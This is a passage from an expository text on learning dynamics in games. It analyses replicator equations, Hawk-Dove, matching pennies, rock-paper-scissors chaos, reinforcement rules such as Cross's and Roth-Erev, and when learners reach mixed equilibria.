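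The learner that starts with the higher probability of Hawk ends up always playing Hawk, and the other always plays Dove. Both ln(x(1 − x)) and ln(y(1 − y)) change at the rate (1 − 2x)(1 − 2y)/3, so the ratio of x(1 − x) to y(1 − y) stays constant. Suppose the learners start at 0.11 and 0.09. At first both play Hawk more often, as the one-population equation would predict. When the first learner reaches 1/2, the second is at about 0.30. From then on Hawk is the worse action for the second learner, so its probability of Hawk falls back toward 0 while the first learner's rises to 1. The first learner then earns 1 per game and the second 1/3, whereas each would earn 1/2 at the mixed equilibrium. The second learner can't do better by changing its own play, since Hawk against Hawk earns nothing. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) describes a laboratory experiment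 in which people moved toward the same unequal outcome.

For two separate learners, Hawk-Dove is a coordination game. If we swap the names of the second learner's actions, so that y becomes 1 − y, the equations become those of the coordination game at a third of the speed. When a learner plays against itself, we can't make this swap for one side only, which is why the two games looked so different in the one-population case.

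### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, let the first learner be the one who wins when the coins match. A win pays 1 and a loss 0, and x and y are the probabilities of heads. Heads leads tails by 2y − 1 for the first learner and by 1 − 2x for the second, which gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1),

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

The only equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2), and its eigenvalues are ±i/2, so nearby paths take about 12.6 units of time to circle it. To see whether they also drift inward or outward, take the product

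P = x(1 − x)y(1 − y).

Its logarithm changes at the rate

(1 − 2x)(2y − 1) + (1 − 2y)(1 − 2x) = 0,

so P stays constant. It is largest at the equilibrium, where it is 1/16, and zero on the edges of the square of possible mixes. Each value in between belongs to a closed curve around the equilibrium, and the learners follow that curve forever. From a start at (0.8, 0.5), each probability swings between 0.2 and 0.8, and the first learner's expected payoff swings between 0.4 and 0.6. Over a full circuit both mixes average one half, and so do both payoffs.

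*Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* (Hofbauer, 1996) gives a biological example of the same motion, Richard Dawkins's "battle of the sexes". Males are either faithful or philandering, and females either insist on a long courtship or do not. When most females insist, faithful males do better, but once most males are faithful, females do better without spending time on courtship. Philanderers then spread, and females again do better by insisting.

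A similar quantity is conserved in every zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium (p, q). As before, the relative entropy from p to x falls at a rate equal to p's payoff advantage over x. Against any opponent, p earns the value of the game, v, so this advantage is v − x·Ay. The second learner's payoffs are the negatives of the first's, so the relative entropy from q to y falls at the rate x·Ay − v. The two rates cancel, so the sum of the relative entropies stays constant, and one learner can move closer to its equilibrium mix only while the other moves away from its own.

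Hawk-Dove and matching pennies between them cover the two-action games with a single interior equilibrium. Let δ be the bracket a₁₁ − a₁₂ − a₂₁ + a₂₂ from the ESS test, calculated for each learner from its own payoffs, with the first learner's action as the row and the second's as the column in both cases. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium satisfy

λ² = δ₁δ₂x(1 − x)y(1 − y).

If the brackets have the same sign, one eigenvalue is positive and the equilibrium is a saddle. If their signs differ, the eigenvalues are imaginary and closed orbits surround the equilibrium. In a symmetric game the two brackets are equal, so two separate learners face a saddle whether or not the equilibrium is an ESS. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (2026) gives a probability of 1/4 that an interior equilibrium exists when the payoffs are independent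 draws from a normal distribution. By symmetry, half of these equilibria are saddles and half are centres of closed orbits.

### Why no interior equilibrium attracts two learners

The same obstacle exists with any number of actions. Eshel and Akin (1983), in *Coevolutionary Instability of Mixed Nash Solutions*, traced it to a conserved volume, and Hofbauer later found a short proof. It replaces the probabilities by the logarithms of their ratios, Xᵢ = ln(xᵢ/x₁) and Yⱼ = ln(yⱼ/y₁). The average payoffs cancel in these ratios, leaving

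dXᵢ/dt = (Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)₁ and dYⱼ/dt = (Bx)ⱼ − (Bx)₁.

The first learner's coordinates move at rates that depend only on the second learner's mix, and vice versa. Over a short time, all points in a small block of starting points that have the same Y shift by the same amount in the X directions, like cards sliding in a deck. This changes the block's shape but not its volume, and the same is true of the shift in the Y directions.

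If an interior equilibrium were asymptotically stable, a small ball of starting points around it would eventually fit inside a ball half as wide, so its volume would have shrunk, which is impossible. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) notes that the same argument rules out attracting cycles and every other kind of attractor in the interior.

Volume in the original probabilities changes only because of the speed at which the learners move. In matching pennies, dividing both rates by P = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) gives (2y − 1)/(y(1 − y)) for x and (1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)) for y. The paths stay the same, but each rate now depends only on the other learner's mix, so area is preserved. In general, the divisor is the product of all the probabilities.

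The proof fails for a learner that plays against itself, because its payoffs depend on its own mix. In Hawk-Dove, ln(x/(1 − x)) then grows at the rate (1 − 2x)/3. This rate is lower for larger x, so trajectories from different starting points get closer together and all converge to the equilibrium.

Two learners can still converge to pure strategies, which lie infinitely far away in the logarithmic coordinates. Hofbauer and Sigmund state that a rest point of the two-population equation is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium. The folk theorem shows that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. For the converse, an asymptotically stable point must still attract nearby paths after the actions it doesn't use are deleted. It lies in the interior of this smaller game, so by the volume argument the smaller game can have only one state, which means that each learner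 uses a single action. A stable pure pair must be a Nash equilibrium. If it weren't strict, some learner would have a second action that earned just as much. Every mixture of the two actions would then be a rest point, so paths that started at mixtures near the pure pair would stay there instead of converging to it.

The volume argument also works with three or more learners, because each learner's payoffs still depend only on the others' mixes. Ritzberger and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, studied sets of mixes rather than single points. They considered sets made up of all the mixes of certain actions, and characterised which of these attract. Suppose each player in matching pennies also has a third action that always pays −1. The learners abandon the third action, so the set of mixes of heads and tails attracts them, although no single mix in it does.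 Ritzberger and Weibull proved that every attracting set of this kind contains a Nash equilibrium. Here the set contains the half-and-half equilibrium, but that tells us little about what the learners are doing at any given time.

In a symmetric game, if λ is an eigenvalue of the one-population equation at an interior equilibrium, then λ and −λ are both eigenvalues of the two-population equation at the same point. The eigenvalue λ describes deviations that the two learners share, and −λ describes equal and opposite deviations. So if a learner that meets itself converges to the equilibrium exponentially, two learners with equal and opposite deviations move away from it at the same rate. In rock-paper-scissors with a win worth 2, for example, a learner that meets itself spirals in at the rate 1/6, and the difference between two separate learners spirals out at the same rate.

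### Selten's theorem

Biologists had found the same limit in the static theory. In *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978; journal publication 1980), Selten proved that a contest between animals in different roles has no mixed ESS. Each animal in such a contest knows its role, such as territory owner or intruder, so a strategy has two parts, a mix x to use as owner and a mix y to use as intruder.

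Suppose that (x, y) is an ESS and that x uses more than one action. Consider a mutant that replaces x with one of those actions and keeps y. Every action in x is an equally good reply to y, so the mutant earns as much against residents as residents earn against each other. The second ESS condition therefore requires residents to do better against mutants than mutants do against each other. But the mutant uses its new action only as the owner, and its opponent, as the intruder, plays y whether it is a mutant or a resident. The two payoffs are therefore equal, and the condition fails. Geritz (2011) uses the same kind of mutant in lecture notes to prove that an ESS of such a game must be a strict equilibrium, and hence pure.

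In Hawk-Dove, the half-and-half mix stops being an ESS once the animals can recognise roles, such as owner and intruder. Mutants that play Hawk as owners and Dove as intruders can then invade. Mutants and residents both earn 1/2 on average against residents, who mix equally in both roles. When two mutants meet, the owner earns 1 and the intruder 1/3, an average of 2/3. A resident averages only 1/2 against mutants, so the mutants spread. Roles need not depend on ownership. The University of Helsinki's *Asymmetric games (bimatrix games)* describes an "Assessor" that plays Hawk when it is the stronger animal and Dove when it is the weaker.

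In a contest with roles, the ESSs are the strict equilibria, which are also the asymptotically stable points of the two-population equation, so the static and dynamic tests agree. They can disagree in a symmetric game, as they did in Zeeman's three-action game.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

With two actions each, two learners can only approach a corner or follow a closed curve, apart from the special paths into a saddle. With three actions each, they have four free probabilities between them, and their motion can be chaotic. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, showed this numerically for rock-paper-scissors. In their version, a win scores 1 and a loss −1, while a tie gives ε to the first learner and −ε to the second. Their example is two broadcasters competing for an audience. Viewers prefer sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports,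 but when both channels show the same thing, they prefer one channel's version.

The game is zero-sum and its equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for both learners, so the sum of the two relative entropies stays constant. When the payoff for a tie is zero, the simulated motion is regular, and each path winds around a doughnut-shaped surface without exactly repeating itself. When ε is 0.25 or 0.5, some of these surfaces break up and the paths on them become chaotic. Sato and colleagues measured the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate, which is positive if the motion is chaotic. With ε = 0.5, they started the first learner at (0.5, 0.01, 0.49) and the second at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The rate was about 0.062, so a small difference between two starts doubles about every 11 units of time. But when the first learner started at (0.5, 0.05, 0.45), the path was regular. Chaotic and regular paths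 lie so close together that one can't predict which kind a given start will produce.

The chaotic learners earn the equilibrium payoff on average, although their payoffs vary more from game to game than at the equilibrium. Sato and colleagues argue that intelligent players may be expected to learn chaotically. If an opponent's learning followed a regular path, a player could extrapolate it and profit, so such a path suggests that the learners are too crude to represent people. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners either converge to the equilibrium or become unpredictable. Their own example only weakly supports the second possibility. When a learner uses Cross's rule with a step size of 0.01, a small forecasting error takes more than 2,000 trials to double, so a patient opponent could still predict the learner's mix a few hundred games ahead.

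If the tie payoffs don't cancel, the game is no longer zero-sum and the learners move toward the boundary. When ties paid −0.1 to one learner and 0.05 to the other, both learners cycled from Rock to Paper to Scissors, and each phase was longer than the last by a steady amount. In the one-population game, each phase is instead a fixed multiple of the one before. With tie payoffs of 0.1 and −0.05, the phases also lengthened, but irregularly.

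Cycling occurs in many games beyond a few famous ones. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, drew payoff matrices at random and looked for best-reply cycles, in which the players take turns switching to their best replies and eventually return to where they started. With ten actions per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, 97.3% of games have at least one such cycle. In simulations of games with 20 actions per player, the size of the cycles predicted fairly well how often six learning rules, including the two-population equation and a Bush-Mosteller rule, failed to converge. Pangallo and colleagues present random games as a baseline, since games designed by people may be more orderly.

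### Hofbauer's conjecture

No interior equilibrium attracts two separate learners, but some are stable, meaning that learners who start nearby stay nearby. Every interior equilibrium of a zero-sum game is stable because the sum of the relative entropies can't grow. The same is true of any game that can be made zero-sum by multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant and adding constants that depend only on the opponent's action, since neither change affects which actions a player prefers. Hofbauer asked in 1996 whether isolated stable interior equilibria occur only in games of this kind, and he and Sigmund conjectured in their 2003 survey that they do.

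They stated the conjecture in terms of Nash-Pareto pairs. An interior equilibrium (p, q) is such a pair if, whenever one player would gain by using its current mix instead of its equilibrium mix, the other would lose. Matching pennies meets this condition because one player gains (2x − 1)(2y − 1)/2 and the other gains the negative of this. Hawk-Dove does not, because both players gain −(2/3)(x − 1/2)(y − 1/2), which is positive when one plays Hawk too often and the other too rarely. An interior equilibrium is a Nash-Pareto pair exactly when the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. With this condition, they were also trying to find a role for mixtures after Selten's theorem. Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, show that the condition is equivalent to a version of the ESS in which residents only have to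 outperform mutants in one of the two roles.

For two actions, the conjecture follows from the classification above, because closed orbits require brackets of opposite signs, and every game with such brackets is equivalent to a zero-sum game. With more actions, eigenvalues come in pairs λ and −λ, so the equilibrium is unstable unless they all lie on the imaginary axis. If they do, the linear approximation doesn't determine whether the equilibrium is stable. Hofbauer calculated the next terms for games with three actions per player. Near the equilibrium, the motion combines two oscillations with different frequencies. In almost all games that aren't equivalent to zero-sum games, these terms make at least one oscillation grow from some nearby starts. The growth is very slow at first, so a simulation can look stable for a long time before the path moves away from the equilibrium.

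This calculation leaves out exceptional payoffs, and Hofbauer did not extend it to larger games. No proof or counterexample for the replicator equation appears to have followed, though later results come close. *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2004) proved that a mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable under every smoothed best-response dynamic of a certain class if and only if the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) proved, for any number of players, that if a mixed equilibrium meets a stability condition designed for many learning dynamics at once, then no nearby joint deviation gives every player a gain of the kind in the Nash-Pareto condition. Both results assume stability across a family of learning rules, while the conjecture assumes it only for the replicator equation.

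*Piecewise Linear Hamiltonian Flows Associated to Zero-Sum Games* (2010) described a parallel conjecture for the best-response dynamic as open. An undated seminar abstract from IMPAN, the mathematics institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, announces joint work with van Strien and D. Turaev showing that this conjecture is false. Even if the argument is right, it does not settle the replicator version, because the two dynamics can have different stable points.

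### Whose strategy the learner meets

Whether trial and error can find a mixed equilibrium thus depends on who the opponent is as well as on the payoffs. Intermediate cases show how much self-play is necessary. Suppose two learners play Hawk-Dove, and each meets a copy of itself in a share k of its games and the other learner in the rest. The first learner's equation is then

dx/dt = (1/3)x(1 − x)(1 − 2kx − 2(1 − k)y),

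and the second's is the same with x and y exchanged. Close to the equal mix, the average of x and y approaches one half at the rate 1/6 for every k. The difference between them grows at the rate (1 − 2k)/6, so it shrinks only if k is above 1/2. The learners find the mixed equilibrium if they meet themselves in more than half their games, and otherwise one becomes the Hawk and the other the Dove.

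A learner that plays only against copies of itself may still not converge to an interior equilibrium if it can see which role it has. If it keeps one mix for when it is the owner and another for when it is the intruder, each mix earns its payoffs against the other. As Hofbauer and Sigmund show for populations, these two mixes follow the two-population equation, apart from a factor for how often each role occurs. In Hawk-Dove, such an agent almost always learns to play Hawk in one role and Dove in the other, whereas an otherwise identical agent that can't see its role learns to play each strategy half the time. Two separate learners can reach mixed equilibria under some modified learning rules, but not under Cross's rule in the limit of small steps.

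## What finite steps and chance do to the learner

The replicator equation describes learning in infinitely small steps, with chance averaged out. A real learner takes a finite step after each trial, in a direction that depends on which actions it and its opponent happened to take. The effects of finite steps and chance are easiest to understand separately, so we start with a learner that takes finite steps but is not affected by chance.

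### Steps without chance

Suppose a learner uses exponential weights in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1 and a loss −1. It plays against copies of itself, and at each step it finds out what every action earns on average against its current mix. It then multiplies each probability by an exponential and divides by the total:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ exp(α(Ax)ᵢ)/Z, where Z = (sum of xⱼ exp(α(Ax)ⱼ)).

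The number α is the learning rate. Under the replicator equation, this learner would follow a closed orbit, and the relative entropy D from the equilibrium p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to its mix would stay constant. With finite steps, D changes by

D(x′) − D(x) = −(sum of pᵢ ln(x′ᵢ/xᵢ)) = ln Z − αp·Ax = ln Z,

because p earns 0 against every mix.

Z is an average of exponentials, weighted by the learner's probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, Z is at least the exponential of the average exponent, with equality only if all the exponents are the same. The average exponent is αx·Ax, which is zero because a mix played against itself in a symmetric zero-sum game breaks even. So Z is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all three actions earn the same, which happens only at p. If the learner starts from any other mix that uses all three actions, D rises at every step.

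At (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), for example, Rock earns −0.1, Paper 0.3 and Scissors −0.2. With α = 0.1, the learner multiplies the three probabilities by 0.9900, 1.0305 and 0.9802. The products sum to Z = 1.000201, so the new mix is about (0.4949, 0.3091, 0.1960), and D rises from about 0.0702 to 0.0704.

D can't level off either. If it stayed bounded, the learner would keep returning close to some interior mix at which another step leaves D unchanged. The equilibrium is the only such mix, and D is already above its value there. The learner therefore spirals out toward the edge, however small α is.

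A smaller learning rate slows the spiral. The rise in one step is about α²/2 times the variance of the payoffs across actions, and a unit of time contains 1/α steps, so the rise per unit of time is proportional to α. Near the equilibrium, the distance from it grows by about 20% per turn when α = 0.1 and about 2% when α = 0.01.

An interior ESS is more robust because the pull toward it per unit of time doesn't weaken as the steps get smaller. In Hawk-Dove, each step multiplies a small distance from one half by 1 − α/6, so the equilibrium still attracts the learner for any α below 12.

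### Averages under a fixed learning rate

In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, the average of the learner's mixes stays close to the equilibrium even as the mix itself moves outward. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so ln Z is never more than α²/2. Adding up the changes in ln xₖ over K steps shows that action k earns at most

ln(1/xₖ(0))/(αK) + α/2

per game against the average mix. In the long run this is α/2, or 0.05 when α = 0.1.

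Avramopoulos (2020), in *Evolution toward a Nash equilibrium*, set out to extend this kind of result to all symmetric two-player games. The main theorem is that, in games with n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, under a fixed learning rate α, no action earns more in the long run than n(exp(α) − 1) above what the average mix earns against itself.

Rock-paper-scissors with a win worth half a loss is a counterexample to the theorem. At each step, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities changes by exactly α times the payoff difference. Each stay near a corner is therefore still about twice as long as the one before, and the average still goes round the Shapley triangle. At the triangle's corner (4/7, 1/7, 2/7), the best reply earns 1/7 more than the average mix, or 0.095 after rescaling the payoffs to between 0 and 1. With α = 0.01, the theorem would allow a gap of only 0.030. Avramopoulos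 has withdrawn the paper's most striking conclusion, that there is an efficient way to approximate equilibria in all two-player games, but traces the error to a different step in the argument.

An earlier lemma in the paper, which does hold, bounds the same payoff gap after K steps by 1/(αK) times a weighted average of ln(1/xⱼ), where the xⱼ are the learner's latest probabilities. The gap therefore goes to zero as K grows if no probability approaches zero, as in the continuous case.

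Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014), in *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, studied a continuous-time version of exponential weights in which players observe their payoffs with random errors. In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the players' time averages still converge to equilibrium, however large the errors are, if the players gradually lower their learning rates.

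### Pure strategies as traps

A learner that uses Cross's rule and has an action with probability 1 takes no other action, so every pure strategy is a trap. It can also end up in a trap from a mixed strategy, because it may take the same action at every trial from some point on. Suppose an action has probability x and always pays at least r. Each time the learner takes it, the combined probability of the other actions shrinks at least by the factor 1 − θr. The chance that the learner takes this action forever is therefore at least

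x · (1 − (1 − x)(1 − θr)) · (1 − (1 − x)(1 − θr)²) · ...

This infinite product is positive because the amounts subtracted from 1 shrink geometrically.

If all payoffs are above some positive r, the learner is certain to end in a pure strategy. At every trial, at least one of its n actions has probability 1/n or more, so the chance that an endless run of that action starts now is at least some fixed positive number. Whenever a run ends, the next trial again has at least this chance of starting an endless run, so one eventually starts. The argument assumes nothing about the opponent, so it also applies to any number of learners who play each other.

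Chasparis (2017) proved a related result in *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* for learners that use a fixed step size but occasionally choose an action at random. As the random choices become rarer, the learners' long-run distribution concentrates on combinations of pure strategies, which rules out mixed equilibria. The proof requires only that all payoffs are positive. Earlier proofs needed much stronger conditions, such as a potential function (a single quantity that reflects every player's incentives).

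A learner may settle on a poor pure strategy. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, cite a result by the economist Brian Arthur that a learner with a constant step size and no opponent can converge to any action, however poor. Ianni, in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Throught Reinforcement*, criticizes Cross's rule because players who use it may fail to learn even a strict equilibrium.

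Payoffs of exactly zero can remove some of the traps. In Hawk-Dove, Hawk earns 0 against Hawk, so when a learner that plays against copies of itself has almost given up Dove, its mix changes only in trials where it or the copy plays Dove. Each is equally likely to be the one that does. If the copy plays Dove, the learner's probability of Dove shrinks slightly, but if the learner does, that probability jumps by about θ/3. A run of Hawk therefore always ends. Because Dove earns at least 1/3 against either action, the chance that the learner plays Dove forever after a run of Hawk is always at least some fixed positive number. With any fixed step size below 1, the learner is therefore certain to end up always playing Dove, although that is not an equilibrium.

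Matching pennies has no traps of this kind if the payoff for a loss is 0. At every pair of pure strategies, one player is losing, so that player's mix doesn't change and the player eventually tries the other side of the coin. If the payoff for a loss were 0.1 instead, both learners would be certain to stop mixing, although the replicator paths would be the same.

In Hawk-Dove, an exponential-weights learner does not get stuck on one action if it sees what both actions would have earned in each trial. If its learning rate is θ, its log odds of playing Hawk rise by θ/3 when the copy plays Dove and fall by θ/3 when the copy plays Hawk. A learner that plays mostly Dove meets mostly Doves, so its probability of playing Hawk rises again, and it never stops mixing. It has the same replicator limit as the learner that uses Cross's rule.

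Two separate exponential-weights players can still stop mixing at a strict equilibrium, where each sees that its other actions give lower payoffs. *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* (2024) proves that, for any strict equilibrium, the players have a positive chance of choosing it at every stage. If a game has at least one strict equilibrium, their strategies converge to the boundary with probability 1.

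### How long the learner stays near an equilibrium

When the steps are small and the interior equilibrium attracts, the learner takes an extremely long time to end in a trap. When the earlier Hawk-Dove learner, which uses Cross's rule against copies of itself, has a mix near one half, each trial moves the mix back toward the equilibrium by θ/6 of its distance on average, while the random part of the change has a variance of 7θ²/72. These two effects balance when the variance of the mix is 7θ/24, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.054 for θ = 0.01.

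To stop playing Hawk, the learner needs a run of luck long enough to outweigh this pull. The expected number of trials before this happens can be estimated with large deviations theory. For each x below 1/2, there is a positive number b(x) for which the average of exp(−b(x) × (change in x)/θ) over one trial is 1. The integral of b(x) from 0 to 1/2 is about 0.26 when computed numerically, so the expected number of trials grows roughly like exp(0.26/θ) as θ shrinks. This factor is about 14 for θ = 0.1 and on the order of 10¹¹ for θ = 0.01.

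Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, proved that when a population of N members who revise their actions one at a time gets near an attractor, it stays there for a time that exceeds an exponential function of N. They call a state metastable if the process is certain to leave it eventually, but the expected time until it leaves grows without limit as N increases. Each revision changes an action's share of the population by 1/N, which plays the role of θ. Their theorem doesn't cover Cross's rule because the steps in that rule vary in size.

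This is compatible with Börgers and Sarin's theorem, which covers only a fixed time t. As θ shrinks, the t/θ trials in that time become far fewer than exp(0.26/θ). A learner with θ = 0.01 that starts with a Hawk probability of 0.1 gets close to the equilibrium within about 2,500 trials. It then fluctuates around one half for perhaps 10¹¹ trials before it settles on Dove. The replicator equation describes the learner's behavior over any period someone could observe, but it gives the wrong final state.

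If the equilibrium is only neutrally stable, the learners leave their replicator path much sooner. Suppose two learners use Cross's rule in matching pennies and start exactly at the equilibrium. The winner of the first trial moves by θ/2, which raises the sum of the two relative entropies by about θ²/2. Later trials near the equilibrium raise it by the same amount on average. With θ = 0.01, the sum reaches about 0.1 after 2,000 trials. The learners have had time for fewer than two circuits by then, but each probability already swings by about 0.21 on either side of one half. *Mutation-bias learning*, by Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), makes the same point about rock-paper-scissors and studies a small change to Cross's rule that lets it approach interior equilibria.

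Small steps help even less when the equilibrium is a saddle. In *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011) simulated two exponential-weights learners in Hawk-Dove, each of which observed N rounds before it updated. Both started with a Hawk probability of 0.1 and at first moved toward one half together. Then small random differences between them grew until one learner always played Hawk and the other always played Dove. The average time until this happened grew only with the logarithm of N, because the random differences start at a size of about 1/√N and grow exponentially.

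### Steps that shrink with experience

A learner whose steps become smaller over time can avoid the traps. The best-known rule of this kind comes from the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. The learner keeps a positive weight qᵢ for each action and chooses action i with probability qᵢ/Q, where Q is the sum of the weights. It then adds the payoff it receives to qᵢ. *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2014) lists a version of this rule under the name biologists gave it, relative payoff sum.

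If the learner takes action i and earns r, the probability of i rises by

(qᵢ + r)/(Q + r) − qᵢ/Q = r(1 − xᵢ)/(Q + r).

This is Cross's rule with a step size of 1/(Q + r). If a learner starts with a weight of 1 on each of two actions and earns 1 in its first trial, the probability of the action it chose rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After 1,000 trials with an average payoff of 0.5, the weights sum to about 500, and a payoff of 1 changes each probability by at most 0.002.

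Stochastic approximation is the standard method for analysing such learners. It splits each change into a step size times the average direction, plus a random error with mean zero. Here the step size after n trials is roughly proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the learner can follow the path of the differential equation for any length of time. The sum of the squares 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... is finite, so the total variance of all the errors still to come goes to zero. The learner therefore follows the equation more and more closely over time. With a constant step size, the errors never shrink to zero as long as the learner keeps mixing.

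Because Q grows by the learner's payoff in each trial, it is close to n times the average payoff ū if ū is nearly constant. Measuring time by ln n instead of n then gives

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)/ū.

This is the payoff-adjusted replicator equation, which Maynard Smith introduced. For a learner that meets copies of itself, dividing by ū changes only the speed along each path.

Learning becomes very slow because each additional unit of time requires multiplying the number of trials by e, or about 2.7. In Hawk-Dove, the distance from the equilibrium eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many trials. Halving every payoff and then adding 1/2 changes the exponent to −1/9, so halving the distance takes 512 times as many trials.

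### Points the Roth-Erev learner cannot reach

The equation alone doesn't determine where a learner with shrinking steps can end up. Hopkins and Posch show this by comparing the Roth-Erev rule with Arthur's variant, whose step size after n trials is about 1/(Cn) for a constant C. In their example, action U always pays 2 and action D always pays 1. Both learners tend toward U on average, but Arthur's learner can converge to D if C is less than 1.

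To see why, suppose the learner keeps taking D. Under Arthur's rule, the probability of U then falls in proportion to n^(−1/C). If C is less than 1, these probabilities have a finite sum, so the learner may never try U again. Under the Roth-Erev rule, U keeps its weight while the total grows in proportion to n, so the probability of U falls in proportion to 1/n. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the learner is certain to try U again and again. Under Cross's rule with a fixed step size, the probability of an untried action falls geometrically, which is faster than either.

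An action that the learner keeps trying must also gain ground if it pays better than average. Hopkins and Posch consider a rest point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, where some unused action i would earn more than the average. They show that near this point, once action i has accumulated enough weight, the expected value of 1/xᵢ falls at every trial. A positive quantity with this property can't go to infinity, so xᵢ can't go to zero. Hence, if all payoffs are positive and every action starts with a positive weight, the probability of converging to a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium is zero. This rules out the two pure strategies for a Roth-Erev learner that plays Hawk-Dove against copies of itself, and leaves the interior ESS. (Here the Hawk-Hawk payoff must be slightly above zero.)

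Hopkins and Posch also rule out Nash equilibria at which the linear approximation of the payoff-adjusted equation has an unstable direction. Random errors push the learner off such a point in that direction, and the deviation grows. Earlier authors had relied on a theorem by Robin Pemantle that requires errors in every direction. That condition fails on the boundary, because the learner never tries the unused actions. Hopkins and Posch used a later theorem that requires errors only in the unstable directions.

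They conclude that two Roth-Erev learners converge to a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in almost all games equivalent to common-interest games. Two-learner Hawk-Dove is such a game, so one learner becomes the Hawk and the other the Dove, even when the steps shrink.

### Constant-sum games

In constant-sum games, the Roth-Erev rule does better than the ordinary replicator equation. Beggs (2005) proved in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* that when both players use the rule, their average payoffs converge to the value of the game. Their strategies also converge to the equilibrium if it is unique and either pure, or mixed with two actions per player, as in matching pennies.

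The reason is that the limiting equation is related to the payoff-adjusted one. Suppose the two payoffs always sum to c, the game's value to the first learner is v, and this learner currently earns v + e. Let D₁ and D₂ be the relative entropies from an interior equilibrium to the two mixes. Under the ordinary two-population equation, these change at the rates e and −e, which cancel. In the payoff-adjusted equation, each learner divides by its own average payoff, and the rates become e/(v + e) and −e/(c − v − e). It follows that

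d(vD₁ + (c − v)D₂)/dt = −e²(1/(v + e) + 1/(c − v − e)),

which is negative whenever e is not zero. The learner that is currently losing moves closer to its equilibrium mix. It also moves faster, because it divides by a smaller payoff, so over time the approaches outweigh the retreats. The volume argument against interior attractors no longer applies, because each learner's speed now depends on its own mix.

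In matching pennies, e is zero only when one of the learners plays heads half the time. The learners' path crosses these mixes without staying there, so it converges to the equilibrium. With three actions, e can stay zero away from the equilibrium. For example, if two learners have identical mixes in rock-paper-scissors, both always earn the value of the game, and under the limiting equation they can circle together forever.

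Even in matching pennies, convergence is extremely slow. The linear approximation at the equilibrium still gives closed orbits, so the attraction comes only from smaller terms. Near the equilibrium, one turn takes about 2π units of time. Time is ln n, where n is the number of trials, so n grows by a factor of about 535 with each turn. The attraction is weakened further by each learner's step size, which is a separate variable in the full limiting system and depends on all the learner's past payoffs rather than on its current average. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, an approximate calculation shows that learners who are 0.3 from the equilibrium after a thousand trials would still be about 0.25 away after a billion.

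Hopkins and Posch point out that Beggs's theorem doesn't automatically extend to games that only become constant-sum after rescaling. Adding a positive constant to one player's payoffs changes the payoff-adjusted equation, which divides by that player's now larger average payoff, but doesn't change the ordinary one.

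## Altered learning rules that reach interior equilibria, and their limits

Two Roth-Erev learners converge to the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, but so slowly that a billion trials bring them only slightly closer to it. Other changes to the learning rule work much faster. Some pull each learner toward a fixed mix of actions, and others make it respond to trends in its payoffs.

### A pull toward a fixed mix

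Suppose that each learner, besides responding to payoffs, drifts toward a fixed mix c that uses every action. The first learner's equation becomes

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay) + M(cᵢ − xᵢ),

and the second learner's changes in the same way. This is a replicator-mutator equation. In biology the added term stands for offspring that play a different action from their parents, and M is the mutation rate. For a learner, the term is a form of exploration.

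In matching pennies, let c be the even mix for both learners. The equilibrium (1/2, 1/2) is still a rest point, and small deviations a and b from it follow

da/dt = b/2 − Ma and db/dt = −a/2 − Mb.

The eigenvalues are −M ± i/2, compared with ±i/2 for the ordinary equation, so the closed orbits become inward spirals. With M = 0.05, a turn still takes 12.6 units of time, but it reduces the distance to the equilibrium to 53% of its starting value. The volume argument no longer applies, because each learner's log odds now change at a rate that depends on its own mix.

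Because c is usually not the equilibrium mix, the learners usually settle away from the equilibrium. Suppose the first learner's c puts 0.8 on heads and the second learner's puts 0.5. With M = 0.05, the learners settle at heads probabilities of about 0.503 and 0.470. The pull on the first learner mostly moves the second. The first learner can rest only if its payoffs push it toward tails as hard as the pull pushes it toward heads, which requires the second learner to play tails more often.

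The error has a simple bound. At a rest point, dividing the equation by xᵢ gives

(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay = M(1 − cᵢ/xᵢ),

which is less than M. No action can therefore earn more than M above the learner's average payoff. In the example, the first learner would gain 0.03 by always playing tails. A smaller M brings the rest point closer to the equilibrium but slows the approach. At M = 0.01, each turn removes only 12% of the distance.

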